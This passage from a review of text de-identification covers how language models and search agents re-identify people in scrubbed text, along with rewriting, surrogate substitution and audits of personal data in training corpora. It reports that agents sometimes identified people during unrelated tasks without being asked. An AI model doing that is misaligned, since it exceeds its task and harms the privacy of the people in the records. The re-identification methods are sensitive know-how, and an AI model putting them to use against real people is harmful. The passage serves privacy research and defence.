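| Direct identifiers only, reasoning model, combined guesses | 6.6% | 81.5% |

The stronger attack improved results much more when the original text was available. With only general information, it still missed more than nine in ten direct identifiers. The model had only 4 billion parameters, so a current large model would probably recover more, but it would still need a source for the missing facts.

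*Anonymity at Risk?* (2023) found the same limit in Swiss court decisions. The best models of the time could name people in masked Wikipedia articles but did poorly on the court decisions. They identified people only in cases the researchers had already solved by hand, and only when given news articles the researchers had selected. An attacker with a web search tool might now find such articles without help.

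### Guessing where a Reddit user lives

An attacker can also learn about someone from the way they write. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for each user's location, age, sex, income and four other attributes. In one example, a user complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 guessed Melbourne, where drivers make this turn. GPT-4's first guesses were right for 85.5% of the attributes, at about a hundredth of the cost of human labour.

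The researchers then scrubbed the comments with an Azure detector, removing places, organisations, people, dates, ages and numbers. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86% to 55%, although the tool had removed every place name it detected. Across all the attributes the tool covers, the effect of scrubbing depended on how hard a detail was for a human reader to work out.

| Difficulty for a human reader | Original comments | Scrubbed comments |
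|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 (often needs a web search) | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 69.2% | 61.5% |

Scrubbing works best on the easiest details because users tend to state them outright. It also helped at level 4, where the clue is often a name the tool can remove, such as that of a local event. The last row is weak evidence because its percentages match 9 and 8 correct guesses out of 13.

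The researchers didn't know the users' real attributes. They inferred these from the comments, sometimes with the help of the forum's name or a web search, and counted GPT-4's guesses as right when they matched. The accuracy figures therefore partly measure whether GPT-4 interprets clues the way people do. Also, correct guesses about city and age provide quasi-identifiers, not a name.

### From clues to one person

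*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often quasi-identifiers are enough to identify someone. The researchers drew 100 profiles from US census data, each with five quasi-identifiers such as date of birth, state and occupation, and added an invented direct identifier to each. GPT-4.1 then wrote a text about each person, written as a medical appointment, a chatbot conversation or a meeting. A tool scrubbed the text, and GPT-4.1 tried to recover the details.

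An attack succeeds if it recovers the direct identifier. Otherwise, a statistical model estimates the chance that someone who matches the recovered quasi-identifiers is the right person, and the attack succeeds if that chance is above 20%, meaning that fewer than five people in the United States match. This measure is more informative than recall, which counts missing a person's sex the same as missing their date of birth, even though the date narrows the search far more.

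The texts came in three versions. One stated the details in standard form, one obscured them with slang or odd formatting, and one had no direct identifiers and only hinted at the quasi-identifiers.

| Share of people identified | Standard | Obscured | Hinted at |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scrubbing | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1, with a general instruction to remove personal information | 26% | 58% | 19% |
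| Average of 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

Azure's tool protected people best overall, but it also removed a lot of harmless text. When details were in standard form, the tools usually caught the direct identifiers, so most of the attacker's remaining successes came from quasi-identifiers. When details were obscured, the tools based on named-entity recognition often missed the direct identifiers too. The tools did little about hints, but the attacker often missed those as well.

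The risk of identification also rises with the number of details about a person. When the text contained nine quasi-identifiers and no direct identifier, the attack identified 60% of people after Presidio had scrubbed it. Detectors have a similar problem with long documents. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, found that even the best existing tools left at least one sensitive value fully readable in 58% of synthetic British documents.

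Iterative anonymisation did much better than the 12 tools when given the exact kinds of detail to hide. The attack then identified 2% of people from standard details and 18% from obscured ones. With the list of categories that Presidio uses, these figures rose to 56% and 84%. A hospital rarely knows in advance which details an attacker will use, so its results may be closer to the higher figures.

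Presidio also worked less well on Spanish and Chinese text than on English. In a smaller test with standard details, the attack identified 48% of people after Presidio had scrubbed English text, compared with 88% for Spanish and 86% for Chinese. Azure and GPT-4.1 did about equally well in all three languages.

These rates do not estimate how often real scrubbed text identifies someone. Krčo and colleagues chose only people whose five quasi-identifiers were almost certain to single them out, and made sure the text contained all five. The attack also never looks anyone up, but assumes the attacker has a register of the whole population with details such as education and marital status. Few attackers have such a register. With only 100 profiles, differences of a few percentage points between tools mean little.

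The 20% threshold is also fairly lenient. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) cites a threshold of 9%, or about one in 11, from the privacy commissioner of Ontario. The paper proposes that a hospital try to identify the patients in its own records before releasing them. For each record, the audit produces a shortlist of candidates that contains the real patient with a chosen level of confidence, and the hospital withholds or further edits any record whose list is too short.

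### Searching the web for a name

The most direct test is to give scrubbed text to an AI agent with web search and see whether it finds the person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) did this with 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, account names and links. The agent correctly identified 226 of the users (67%), named the wrong person for 25, and gave no answer for most of the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

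This was not a strict test of scrubbing, because the summaries still included employers, universities and the names of people the user knew. Many scrubbers would remove some of these. People who link to their LinkedIn page also have little reason to hide their identity. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify.

Their second test used interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI, which Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, had partly redacted and published. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, and judged that it identified nine correctly and two wrongly. An earlier attack by another researcher had matched six of 24 scientists to their published papers. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm these matches, but they are plausible, because a description of a research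 project can point to a paper that names its authors, even when names are redacted from the interview.

In a larger test, the researchers matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. They compared their method with an older one that had linked anonymous Netflix film ratings to public profiles on a film website. The older method needs data in a fixed form, such as a list of films and scores, while a language model can work from ordinary posts.

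| Share of people matched when 99% of the answers are right | |
|---|---|
| Older method | 0.1% |
| Search by similarity of meaning | 4.4% |
| The same search, with a language model checking the candidates | 45.1% |

Most of the improvement came from checking candidates, which people could always do, but only slowly. The language models may have seen some of the Hacker News posts in training, but that can't fully explain the result, because giving the same model more time to reason raised the share from 36.0% to 45.1%.

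Agents also do better than classical matching on the Netflix ratings. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gave both methods very few ratings per person, and agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for classical matching. In a separate test, agents sometimes linked a record to a person while doing a harmless task, even though no one had asked them to identify anyone. A company that lets an agent read scrubbed records might therefore identify people by accident.

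People are easier to identify when there is more text about them. Lermen and colleagues also took Reddit users who discussed films, split each user's posts into two profiles, and tried to match the profiles. When 90% of its answers had to be right, the attack matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both profiles and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten. Consistent pseudonyms in hospital notes create the same risk because they link the notes about each patient.

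## Tests of rewriting and substitution in place of masking

In masked text, any name the detector missed stands out among the placeholders, and the remaining details can still show an attacker whom the text is about. Developers have therefore tried rewriting, which removes revealing details or makes them vaguer, and substitution, which replaces real values with surrogates. Rewriting hides context better than masking, and surrogates make missed names harder to spot, but both methods can introduce false or distorted facts without any sign that the text was changed.

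Suppose a detector misses the last "Keller" in this invented note:

> Maria Keller, keeper of the lighthouse museum in Ardle, has hepatitis B. Keller drinks a bottle of wine a day. Keller's sister will drive her home.

| Method | The note as stored |
|---|---|
| Masking | [NAME], keeper of the lighthouse museum in [PLACE], has hepatitis B. [NAME] drinks a bottle of wine a day. Keller's sister will drive her home. |
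| Rewriting | A woman who works in a museum has hepatitis B. She drinks heavily. A relative will drive her home. |
| Substitution | Anna Brandt, keeper of the lighthouse museum in Penry, has hepatitis B. Brandt drinks a bottle of wine a day. Keller's sister will drive her home. |

In the masked version, "Keller" is obviously a real name that was missed, because the other names are masked. In the version with surrogates, "Keller" could be another false name, but the patient's job running a lighthouse museum is still in the text and could identify them. The rewritten version hides both the name and the job, but a researcher can no longer tell how much the patient drinks.

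### Guess, rewrite, repeat

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, introduced iterative anonymisation, which uses one language model to attack the text and another to repair it:

1. The user lists the attributes to hide, such as location, age and occupation.
2. The attacking model reads the text, guesses each attribute and explains which clues it used.
3. The repairing model receives the text and the guesses, and removes or generalises those clues.
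4. The attacking model tries again on the new text. The loop ends when it can't guess any of the attributes, or after a set number of rounds.

In the invented note, the attacking model would probably start from "Ardle" and the lighthouse museum. If the repairing model replaced these with "a museum on the coast", the next round might show that "coast" still narrows down the region.

The test used the comments of 426 Reddit users, with GPT-4 in both roles. GPT-4 then made a final attempt to guess eight attributes, including age, sex, income and place of birth.

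| Version of the comments | Attributes guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| Original | 86.7% |
| Masked by Azure's tool | 66.3% |
| After three rounds of rewriting | 45.3% |
| After five rounds of rewriting | 41.6% |

The guesses are essential to the method. When GPT-4 rewrote the comments without them, five rounds protected people less than two rounds with them.

Rewriting worked best on the most identifying details. GPT-4 guessed the user's city correctly in 24.6% of cases after masking and in 1.3% after three rounds of rewriting. For countries, the figures were 59.2% and 46.1%. Some of the remaining correct guesses rest on stereotypes. If someone discusses shades of lipstick, a model will guess the writer is a woman even after rewriting removes every mention of the writer's sex, and only a change of topic would prevent that.

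The results may somewhat overstate how well the rewriting works, because it removes the clues that GPT-4 uses, and GPT-4 also judges the final text. Staab and colleagues tried other judges and consider the main results representative, but they acknowledge that a more capable attacker, or one with background knowledge, might do better. In Xin and colleagues' linking test, an attacker who knew three facts about a person still found the right record more than half the time after iterative anonymisation.

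### Training a small model to rewrite

The loop needs two model calls per round, and using GPT-4 means sending the unscrubbed text to another company. Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Privasis*, trained models that are small enough to run on a user's own device. They generated 1.4 million synthetic records, such as medical histories, court papers and text messages, and labelled the personal details in them. They then turned some of the records into training examples:

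1. A program splits a record into chunks of at most 512 characters, because even large models edit long records unreliably.
2. It picks details to hide, favouring the sensitive ones, and decides at random whether to delete each one or make it vaguer.
3. A language model finds every chunk that mentions the detail. It writes one instruction, such as changing a date to "in the coming months", and applies it to all of those chunks.
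4. The program joins the chunks again, and a language model combines the instructions into one request, which can also list facts to keep.

The researchers trained their models on 37,000 examples, each consisting of an original record, a request and the edited record. For the invented note, the request might be to remove the name and describe the drinking more vaguely but keep the diagnosis.

To score an edited record, they check each hidden detail for three kinds of leak. Suppose the detail is how much Keller drinks:

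- **Direct leak:** the words "a bottle of wine a day" are still in the text.
- **Inference leak:** the words are gone, but a language model that reads the edited note and guesses how much the patient drinks produces exactly those words.
- **Proximity leak:** the model's guess has different wording, perhaps "75 centilitres of wine daily", but is at least as close to the truth as its guess from the original note.

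A record passes only if it reveals none of the details it should hide and keeps every fact on the list of facts to preserve. Without the second condition, a program could pass by returning an empty page.

| Share of records | Ordinary set: no leaks | Ordinary set: all facts kept | Ordinary set: passed | Hard set: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privasis-Cleaner, 4 billion parameters | 72.8% | 98.7% | 72.5% | 12.4% |
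| Privasis-Cleaner, 0.6 billion | 68.5% | 98.8% | 68.0% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, before this training | 57.6% | 90.0% | 53.7% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion, before this training | 36.0% | 69.2% | 16.7% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 68.0% | 93.2% | 64.4% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI o3 | 74.6% | 93.6% | 70.3% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | 73.9% | 92.7% | 70.1% | 13.1% |

Training clearly helped the small models. But the larger one's lead over o3 on the ordinary set is about 23 of 1,042 records, which could be chance, and it comes from keeping facts. o3 hid more of the details, 91.5% compared with 86.6%. The argument for using the small model is that the text never has to be sent off-site.

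Kim and colleagues also tested their models on their own synthetic data. The ordinary set contains only records that their editing pipeline handled perfectly, which favours a model trained to imitate that pipeline. The hard set contains records on which the pipeline failed, and some of the requests in it may be close to impossible. Hard requests also more often name a whole group of details, such as everything about locations. There is some evidence that the training carries over to other text. On an outside collection of human rewrites, the 4-billion-parameter model leaked in 10% of cases, the same rate as a model trained on that collection.

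About two-thirds of GPT-5's leaks on the ordinary set were direct, meaning the exact words remained in the rewritten text. Names and dates caused the most problems. Rewriting can handle clues that a detector would never flag, but it still depends on finding every mention.

### Hiding in plain sight

Substitution is meant to make the mentions that a detector misses harder to spot. If a detector finds 98% of the names and a program replaces those with realistic false ones, one name in fifty is real and a reader has to work out which. Carrell, Malin and colleagues (2013), in *Hiding in plain sight*, estimated that this could raise the effective recall of detectors from 94–98% to above 99%.

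How well substitution protects the names a detector misses depends on how many of them readers recognise. Osborne, Trotter and colleagues (2025), in *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*, cite evidence that human readers overlook about 70% of missed names. If those overlooked names count as protected, a detector with 98% recall would have an effective recall of 99.4%, but one with 94% recall would reach only 98.2%.

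Readers did even worse in a recent Dutch test. Builtjes, Bosma and colleagues (2026), in *GHMSCHRFT*, gave five readers 100 hospital reports containing 1,039 surrogates and 21 real details that the researchers' detector had missed. The best reader found three of the 21, and all five together found five. None did significantly better than chance, and several confidently marked surrogate names as real.

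This evidence is encouraging but limited. The team was testing its own system on very few missed details, and the readers' initials match those of five of the paper's authors. The readers also weren't looking for a particular patient. Someone looking for Maria Keller could search the reports for "Keller", and if the surname is rare, a match is unlikely to be a surrogate.

The parrot attack is a more serious problem. The attacker copies the hospital's method by marking everything that looks like an identifier in some of the released notes, training a detector on those marks and running it on the remaining notes. Most of the marked items are surrogates, which replaced identifiers that the hospital's detector found, so the attacker's detector tends to find and miss the same kinds of identifiers. A name that it misses is therefore a good candidate for a real one. According to Osborne and colleagues,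 an attack using machine learning could expose two-thirds of the details that the hospital's detector missed.

### One false name or several

Consistency makes surrogates more useful but can make a missed name easier to spot. Suppose a longer note mentions Keller six times and the detector misses the last mention. Osborne and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the false names:

| Method | Surnames in the stored note |
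|---|---|
| One surrogate throughout | Brandt, Brandt, Brandt, Brandt, Brandt, Keller |
| A new surrogate each time | Brandt, Novak, Silva, Ito, Moreau, Keller |
| A coin toss between repeating the last surrogate and drawing a new one | Brandt, Brandt, Novak, Silva, Silva, Keller |

If every detected name is replaced with the same surrogate, a real name that the detector missed, such as "Keller", stands out. A Markov strategy instead chooses each replacement based only on the previous name. In simulations with a detector that misses 0.1% of identifiers, this strategy cut the share of documents with a leak from 27.1% to 0.1%. At a higher miss rate, the share fell from 94.2% to 57.7%.

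These figures depend heavily on what counts as a leak. For the method that uses one surrogate throughout, the simulation counts every missed identifier as a leak. For the other methods, it counts a leak only when the real value appears more often than the most repeated surrogate. In practice, a reader might not notice that a single "Keller" among the "Brandts" is the real name, since it could be a relative's surrogate. But if the detector misses the name every time, "Keller" appears in all six mentions and none of the methods hides it.

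Changing names also makes the note confusing, because a reader can't tell that the person with hepatitis is the one who drinks. Osborne and colleagues found that modern language models extracted medical information about equally well from all the versions, while some older programs did worse.

Substitution also needs a variety of false names. When Sadani and Kumar had a small language model invent replacements from three fixed examples, it changed a Chinese, a Japanese and a German name all to "Alice Johnson", a name copied from the prompt. They solved this by choosing examples to suit each name's language. Even then, the model used only ten different names for 274 mentions in English documents, compared with 31 from a rule-based generator. An attacker who noticed the ten recurring names could suspect that any other name was real.

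Osborne and colleagues cite an experiment by Patsakis and Lykousas that used short descriptions of 20 celebrities. GPT-3 identified the celebrity in 72.6% of the original descriptions and in none of the versions with consistent surrogates. After the researchers improved the prompt, it identified the celebrity in 69.4% of the versions with surrogates.

### Pseudonyms that can be reversed

Some programs replace personal details only while a text is with an outside company. The user's computer keeps the key and puts the real values back into the model's answer.

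*SurrogateShield* replaces sensitive values with false ones, called surrogates. In a test with 100 messages, an attacking language model recovered none of the original values from surrogates and 1.53% from placeholders. The difference is small, and the tool's developer had tuned its detection thresholds on the evaluation data. Surrogates also cause problems when a question depends on the real values. Someone who asks for nearby restaurants needs roughly the right address, so for such questions the tool changes the house number by two to eight and leaves the real street name in the message.

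Beskorovainyi built a tool that uses placeholders and compared it with existing tools on 1,000 synthetic British documents. The new tool left a whole sensitive value readable in 0.2% of the documents, compared with 58% for the best existing tool. The gap would probably be smaller on real documents, because Beskorovainyi developed the tool on six earlier sets from the same document generator and chose the difficult number formats that it handles.

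The test of restoring the original values is more informative, partly because Beskorovainyi published the rules beforehand and reported a failure. Two language models wrote summaries and replies from the masked documents. In 760 English answers, Beskorovainyi recorded only one placeholder that the tool didn't restore correctly. In Russian, where names change their endings, the tool restored only 94.6% of the name placeholders correctly with the less successful model, and about a quarter of the answers contained at least one wrong name. For example, the surname Kharitonov came back as the plural "Kharitony".

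The models also made up placeholders. In its 380 Russian answers, one model wrote 85 placeholders that the tool had never issued, often for a second organisation that the document didn't mention. No program can restore these, because they don't stand for any real value. Furukawa and Oprea's chatbot also produced stray placeholders, but it had learned them from scrubbed training text.

It is also difficult to match different forms of the same detail. Yuan and Li (2026), in *PrivacyGuard*, consider an assistant that operates a phone when one screen shows a full delivery address and the next shows only "5th Ave." A program that matches exact strings treats these as two places. Yuan and Li's program links them and lets the outside model request one part, such as the city, which the phone fills in. On their own test data, this raised the score for consistent references from 0.04 to 0.81. On phone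 tasks that required such references, completions rose from 8 to 17 out of 30 in one comparison and from 7 to 20 out of 30 in another. However, the links reduce privacy because they show the outside company which details belong together.

### Lost meaning, false facts and computing time

No experiment has compared all three methods on the same text, so this comparison combines results from different tests.

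| | Masking | Rewriting | Surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed names | easy to spot | still common | harder to spot |
| Revealing context | stays | partly removed | mostly stays |
| Lost meaning | the removed values | also exact amounts and wording | the true values |
| Invented facts | none | possible | in every replacement |
| Computing time | low | high | low, unless a language model writes them |

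People rated rewritten online comments well above masked ones in a test by Staab and colleagues. Fifty participants rated edited synthetic comments from 1 to 5, and the ratings were converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Rewritten comments scored 0.89 for readability and 0.73 for preserving the meaning, compared with 0.38 and 0.47 for comments masked by Azure's tool. Further rounds of rewriting added privacy but lost some of the meaning, with that score falling from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three. Staab and colleagues still consider masking suitable for patient records and legal documents, where the owner may need to be sure that nothing else in the text has changed.

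Surrogates are clearly better than placeholders when the stored text will train another detector. Sadani and Kumar trained small detectors on 400 documents and tested them on real-looting text. The F1 was 0.960 after training on the original documents, 0.656 with surrogates from the rule-based generator, and zero with placeholders, because that detector had learned to find only the placeholders. In a smaller comparison, surrogates written by the language model made the text more natural but scored lower than rule-based ones (0.346 against 0.506). This result is more believable because it counts against Sadani and Kumar's own method. They attribute it to the lack of variety in the names.

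Substitution can introduce false facts, which can do more harm than missing ones. In an example Builtjes and colleagues use to illustrate their system, a radiologist compares a patient's chest scan with one from just over three months earlier and finds the picture stable. After substitution, the scans appear nearly sixteen months apart, which might lead a doctor to a different conclusion. Moving all of a patient's dates by the same number of days would avoid this error.

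False alarms are also worse with surrogates, because substitution inserts plausible but false information where masking would leave a visible gap. In 1,320 reports, the Dutch detector flagged 110 spans that did not overlap any identifier.

Rewriting could also introduce errors, for instance by changing "a bottle of wine a day" to "drinks occasionally". Kim and colleagues' test might miss this, because it checks whether the chosen facts survive, not whether the new text contains false ones.

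Processing time and cost matter most for large collections. On an ordinary processor, Sadani and Kumar's program took 1.7 seconds per document with placeholders and 1.6 seconds with rule-based surrogates, but 41.2 seconds when the small language model wrote some of the surrogates. Staab and colleagues put the cost of rewriting with GPT-4 at just under $0.035 per comment per round, so three rounds on a million comments would have cost up to $105,000. The open model Llama 3.1 70B protected the comments almost as well, often for much less.

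## Audits of real training corpora and what developers do

Public text collections that developers use to train language models contain millions of email addresses, and models can repeat some of them. Developers who scrub these collections with pattern matching remove contact details in standard formats but leave people's names. Companies that keep their training data private describe some of their methods, but the disclosures discussed here include no figures for what those methods miss.

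### Counting personal details in C4 and the Pile

In *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora*, Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues (2023) searched two widely used collections. C4 has 365 million English web pages from April 2019. The Pile has 211 million documents from 22 smaller collections, such as research papers, patents and subtitles. They ran Presidio and a set of patterns on both. For C4, they then checked by hand 200 detections of each type from each tool. The last column of the table is Presidio's count multiplied by the share that was correct.

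| C4 | Presidio's detections | Share correct | Estimated real items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 1.44 billion | 52% | 750 million |
| Phone numbers | 19.6 million | 95.5% | 18.7 million |
| Email addresses | 9.1 million | 99% | 9.0 million |
| US bank account numbers | 7.1 million | 0.5% | 36,000 |
| Social security numbers | 2.4 million | 0% | unknown |
| IP addresses | 1.9 million | 26% | 490,000 |
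| Card numbers | 61,000 | 2.5% | 1,500 |
| International bank account numbers | 4,800 | 98.5% | 4,700 |

The estimates for the rarer items are very uncertain. The one for US bank accounts rests on one correct detection out of 200. None of the 200 supposed social security numbers was real, but a sample that size could easily contain no real ones even if 1% of all the detections were correct, which would mean about 24,000 real numbers. The researchers did find some real ones in C4, in a list of dead people's social security numbers, names and locations.

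They also read the 100 C4 documents with the most detections, which had between 999 and 6,888 each. Of these, 31 were lists of mobile phone numbers with the owners' full names, eight were US voter lists with names and addresses, and five were logs of bank transactions. A developer can remove whole pages like these without finding each span. But about 98% of the documents with any detections had six or fewer, so most of the personal information is scattered across ordinary pages.

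Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, searched ten collections for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, and checked up to 100 detections of each type in each collection. They estimated that C4 contains 7.6 million email addresses and 19.7 million phone numbers, similar to the earlier study's estimates. They adapted their search patterns from that study, which makes the agreement slightly less reassuring. In mC4-en, a much larger collection of English web pages, they estimated 201 million email addresses and 4 billion phone numbers, about one phone number per document.

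### How many phone numbers are in the Pile?

Estimates for the Pile disagree badly. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, searched it with a stricter detector called R&R, short for "regexes and rules". When a regex matches a possible phone number, the rules reject it if a word such as "ISBN", "patent" or "ticket" appears just before it, if the area code doesn't exist, or if the number is an obvious dummy such as 123-456-7890.

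| Estimated items in the Pile | Elazar and colleagues | Subramani and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 19.8 million | 12.6 million |
| IP addresses | 4 million | 4.4 million |
| Phone numbers | 38 million | 0.3 million |

The estimates for phone numbers differ by a factor of more than 100. Elazar and colleagues judged 65% of their phone detections in the Pile to be correct. When the 2026 team checked detections made with the same patterns, almost none were phone numbers. Sampling may explain part of the difference, because the 2026 team drew its examples separately from five kinds of text, such as academic writing and dialogue. R&R may also reject some real phone numbers.

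Even R&R's phone number detections were right only about 30% of the time. One false alarm was 2147483647, a number common in computer code that starts with the Dallas area code.

### What CommonPool's cleaning missed

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited the images as well as the text in DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion images with captions. Its creators gathered the collection from web pages saved between 2014 and 2022, and developers use it to train models that connect images with text.

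The researchers downloaded a random 0.1% of the collection, or 12.8 million samples. They ran Presidio on the captions and on text that another program extracted from the images. Presidio raised many false alarms, so for their main findings they used it and keyword searches only to find candidates, then inspected those by eye.

The auditors found credit cards with the owner's name and security code, as well as passports, driving licences and social security numbers. One picture showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. Presidio flagged names in 1.3 million captions and in the text inside 3.3 million images, so a scrubber that reads only captions would probably miss most of the names.

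To count résumés, the researchers searched the text in the images for words such as "curriculum vitae" and could download 3,634 of the matching images. Of these, 805 showed legible documents that were not obviously fake. They matched 168 of those documents to an online profile or news article on at least three points, such as job title, city and university. This implies between 136,000 and 200,000 such images in the full collection. Some of the résumés listed a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

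CommonPool's creators had not removed identifiers from the text, but they had used a face detector so that the download program could blur faces. Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's face detector on 100,000 random images and found 1,445 in which it detected a face but the original detector had not. They looked at all of these and confirmed that 854 contained real human faces, which implies 100 to 119 million images with unblurred faces in the full collection. Most of the faces were small and might be hard to recognise, but 52 of the 854 images had a name in the picture or caption.

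CommonPool includes the position of every detected face so that the download program can blur the faces, but anyone can use those positions to extract them instead. Users can also turn the blurring off.

Image files can contain personal information that is not visible in the picture or caption. About 102,000 images in the sample had location tags. The researchers examined 5,000 of these and found precise coordinates in 28.6%. About 6% of the images with precise coordinates also came with someone's full name.

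### Why audits undercount

Checking detections by hand shows how many are wrong, but not how many private details the tool missed. To count those, someone would have to read whole documents. The 2023 team considered paying crowdworkers to check the detections but decided against it, because that would have shown people's private details to more strangers.

Audits also look for only some kinds of personal information. Elazar and colleagues searched for three types, all with a standard format, and did not look for illnesses, occupations or combinations of quasi-identifiers. Hong and colleagues focused on English text and counted a résumé only if its owner had a public presence online. They did not check most of the roughly 14,000 other possible résumés, and 21.4% of the image links no longer worked.

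Some errors inflate the counts. Many phone numbers and email addresses belong to companies or government offices, and the same address can occur many times. About two-thirds of the documents in the Pile are duplicates. An audit can therefore overstate how many people have an email address in a collection and still understate how much personal information it contains.

### How often models repeat what they read

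An address in the training data is a greater risk if the model can reproduce it. The 2026 study of the Pile tested whether Pythia, a family of models trained on that collection, could do this. The researchers used 483 items that R&R had found and they had confirmed by hand. They gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text before each item and checked whether the model's most likely continuation contained the exact item.

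| Share reproduced exactly | 160 million parameters | 1.4 billion | 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 2.3% | 16.4% | 19.6% |
| IP addresses | 4.7% | 11.8% | 14.2% |
| Phone numbers | 1.6% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Phone numbers with the +1 country code | 1.2% | 1.2% | 4.9% |

Overall, the largest model reproduced 13.6% of the items and the smallest 2.7%. The percentages for phone numbers imply that the largest model reproduced only six of 142, too few to show much about the effect of model size. The trend is much clearer for email addresses, although a 2.8-billion-parameter model matched the largest one.

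The rate for email addresses is more than twice what Huang, Shao and Chang found for Enron addresses in another model trained on the Pile. The two studies used different samples, so this doesn't show that Pythia memorises more.

Subramani and colleagues did not run the same test on a model that had never seen the Pile, so some of the correct answers may be guesses. An email address often contains a name or company that appears in the text just before it. Guessing probably doesn't explain most of the correct answers, because the models that Li and colleagues tested almost never completed invented Enron addresses.

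The attack also requires the text that comes before the item. With only ten tokens of that text, the largest model's output still had an average similarity of 0.34 to the real item, where 1 is an exact match. That figure is hard to interpret because unrelated email addresses can share characters, such as ".com".

The study recommends that developers filter their training data aggressively, but it doesn't test how much this helps. The researchers considered using OLMo, another family of open models, but its developers had already scrubbed the training data. A comparison of models trained on scrubbed and unscrubbed copies of the same web collection would be more useful to developers.

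### What open developers document

Developers usually scrub large collections with patterns. The developers of BLOOM, an open multilingual model from 2022, used an early version of the patterns from the 2023 study of C4. The developers of Dolma, the collection used to train OLMo, used Elazar and colleagues' patterns for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. Those patterns don't recognise phone numbers with the +1 country code, and in the 2026 check, almost none of the strings they flagged as phone numbers in the Pile were phone numbers. Dolma's scrubbing therefore probably missed some real phone numbers and removed many harmless numbers.

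*Olmo 3* (2025), a later model in the same family, took a different approach to PDF files. Its pipeline removed whole documents that contained sensitive personal information, starting with a language model that classified each document's first page. Removing a whole document also removes clues that masking would leave, such as Keller's museum job, but it loses all of its useful text.

*Apertus* (2025) describes an open model trained on text in more than 1,800 languages. Its developers removed personal information and also dropped data from websites that had blocked popular AI crawlers by January 2025, including data collected before the block. CommonPool's creators relied on web pages saved before many sites introduced such blocks.

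The Apertus team also changed the training itself to reduce memorisation. In ordinary training, the model learns to predict every token. With their method, called Goldfish loss, training skips about 2% of the tokens. The model minimises

L = −(1/|G|) Σ Gᵢ log Pr(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁),

where Gᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens that are not skipped. A calculation on the preceding 50 tokens determines which ones to skip, so repeated copies of a long passage should have the same gaps.

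This should work better for long passages than for personal details. If each token has an independent 2% chance of being skipped, a 200-token passage has about a 2% chance (0.98²⁰⁰) of having no gaps, while a ten-token email address has about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰). Most email addresses would therefore have no gaps to protect them, so the developers still need to scrub them.

Many developers don't describe any scrubbing. *From Data to Device* (2026), which presents a German model small enough to run on a phone, notes that few papers report anonymising training data. The model's developers believe they are the first to describe this step explicitly as part of a training pipeline. That claim seems too strong, given the earlier work on Dolma and Apertus, but it suggests how rare such descriptions are.

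### Why names usually stay

The 2023 team could not write a useful pattern for names, and trained models make many errors when detecting them. Presidio flagged 1.44 billion spans in C4 as names, but nearly half were not, so masking them all would have damaged about 690 million harmless spans.

Many names also belong to public figures. About 113,000 samples in the CommonPool audit mention a celebrity. A model trained without such names could not answer questions about politicians, authors or athletes. Most detectors can't distinguish the names of public figures from those of private people.

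Processing time is another obstacle. The 2026 study calls model-based detectors "infeasibly slow" for pretraining collections, although the 2023 team had run Presidio on all of C4 and the Pile. As a rough estimate, at the 1.7 seconds per document that Sadani and Kumar measured on an ordinary processor, C4 would take about 20 years on one processor, or a week on 1,000. Apertus trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100 times as many as C4 contains, so processing its data would take the same 1,000 processors about two years. Faster hardware would shorten this considerably.

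### What companies disclose

OpenAI (2025) says in *Privacy Designed With Intelligence* that it prepares its training data in several steps:

1. It tries to leave out sources with restricted access and sites that mainly collect personal information.
2. It removes duplicate content, including repeated personal data.
3. It masks the remaining personal information with its own tool, Privacy Filter.

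The company also trains its models to refuse requests for private information, even if that information is available online.

These steps address several problems the audits found. Leaving out sites that collect personal information should remove documents like the phone lists in C4, and removing duplicates should reduce memorisation. Refusals are a weaker protection because the information may still be in the model's weights.

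When it released Privacy Filter in 2026, OpenAI said that it uses a fine-tuned version in its own work. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data*, these uses include data minimisation, or keeping no more personal data than necessary. Neither OpenAI nor Bloomberg Law says how much the internal version misses. The released version's scores are a poor guide to this, because further training raised scores on unfamiliar text so much. OpenAI warns that the filter is not "an anonymization tool" and recommends human review for medical, legal and financial text.

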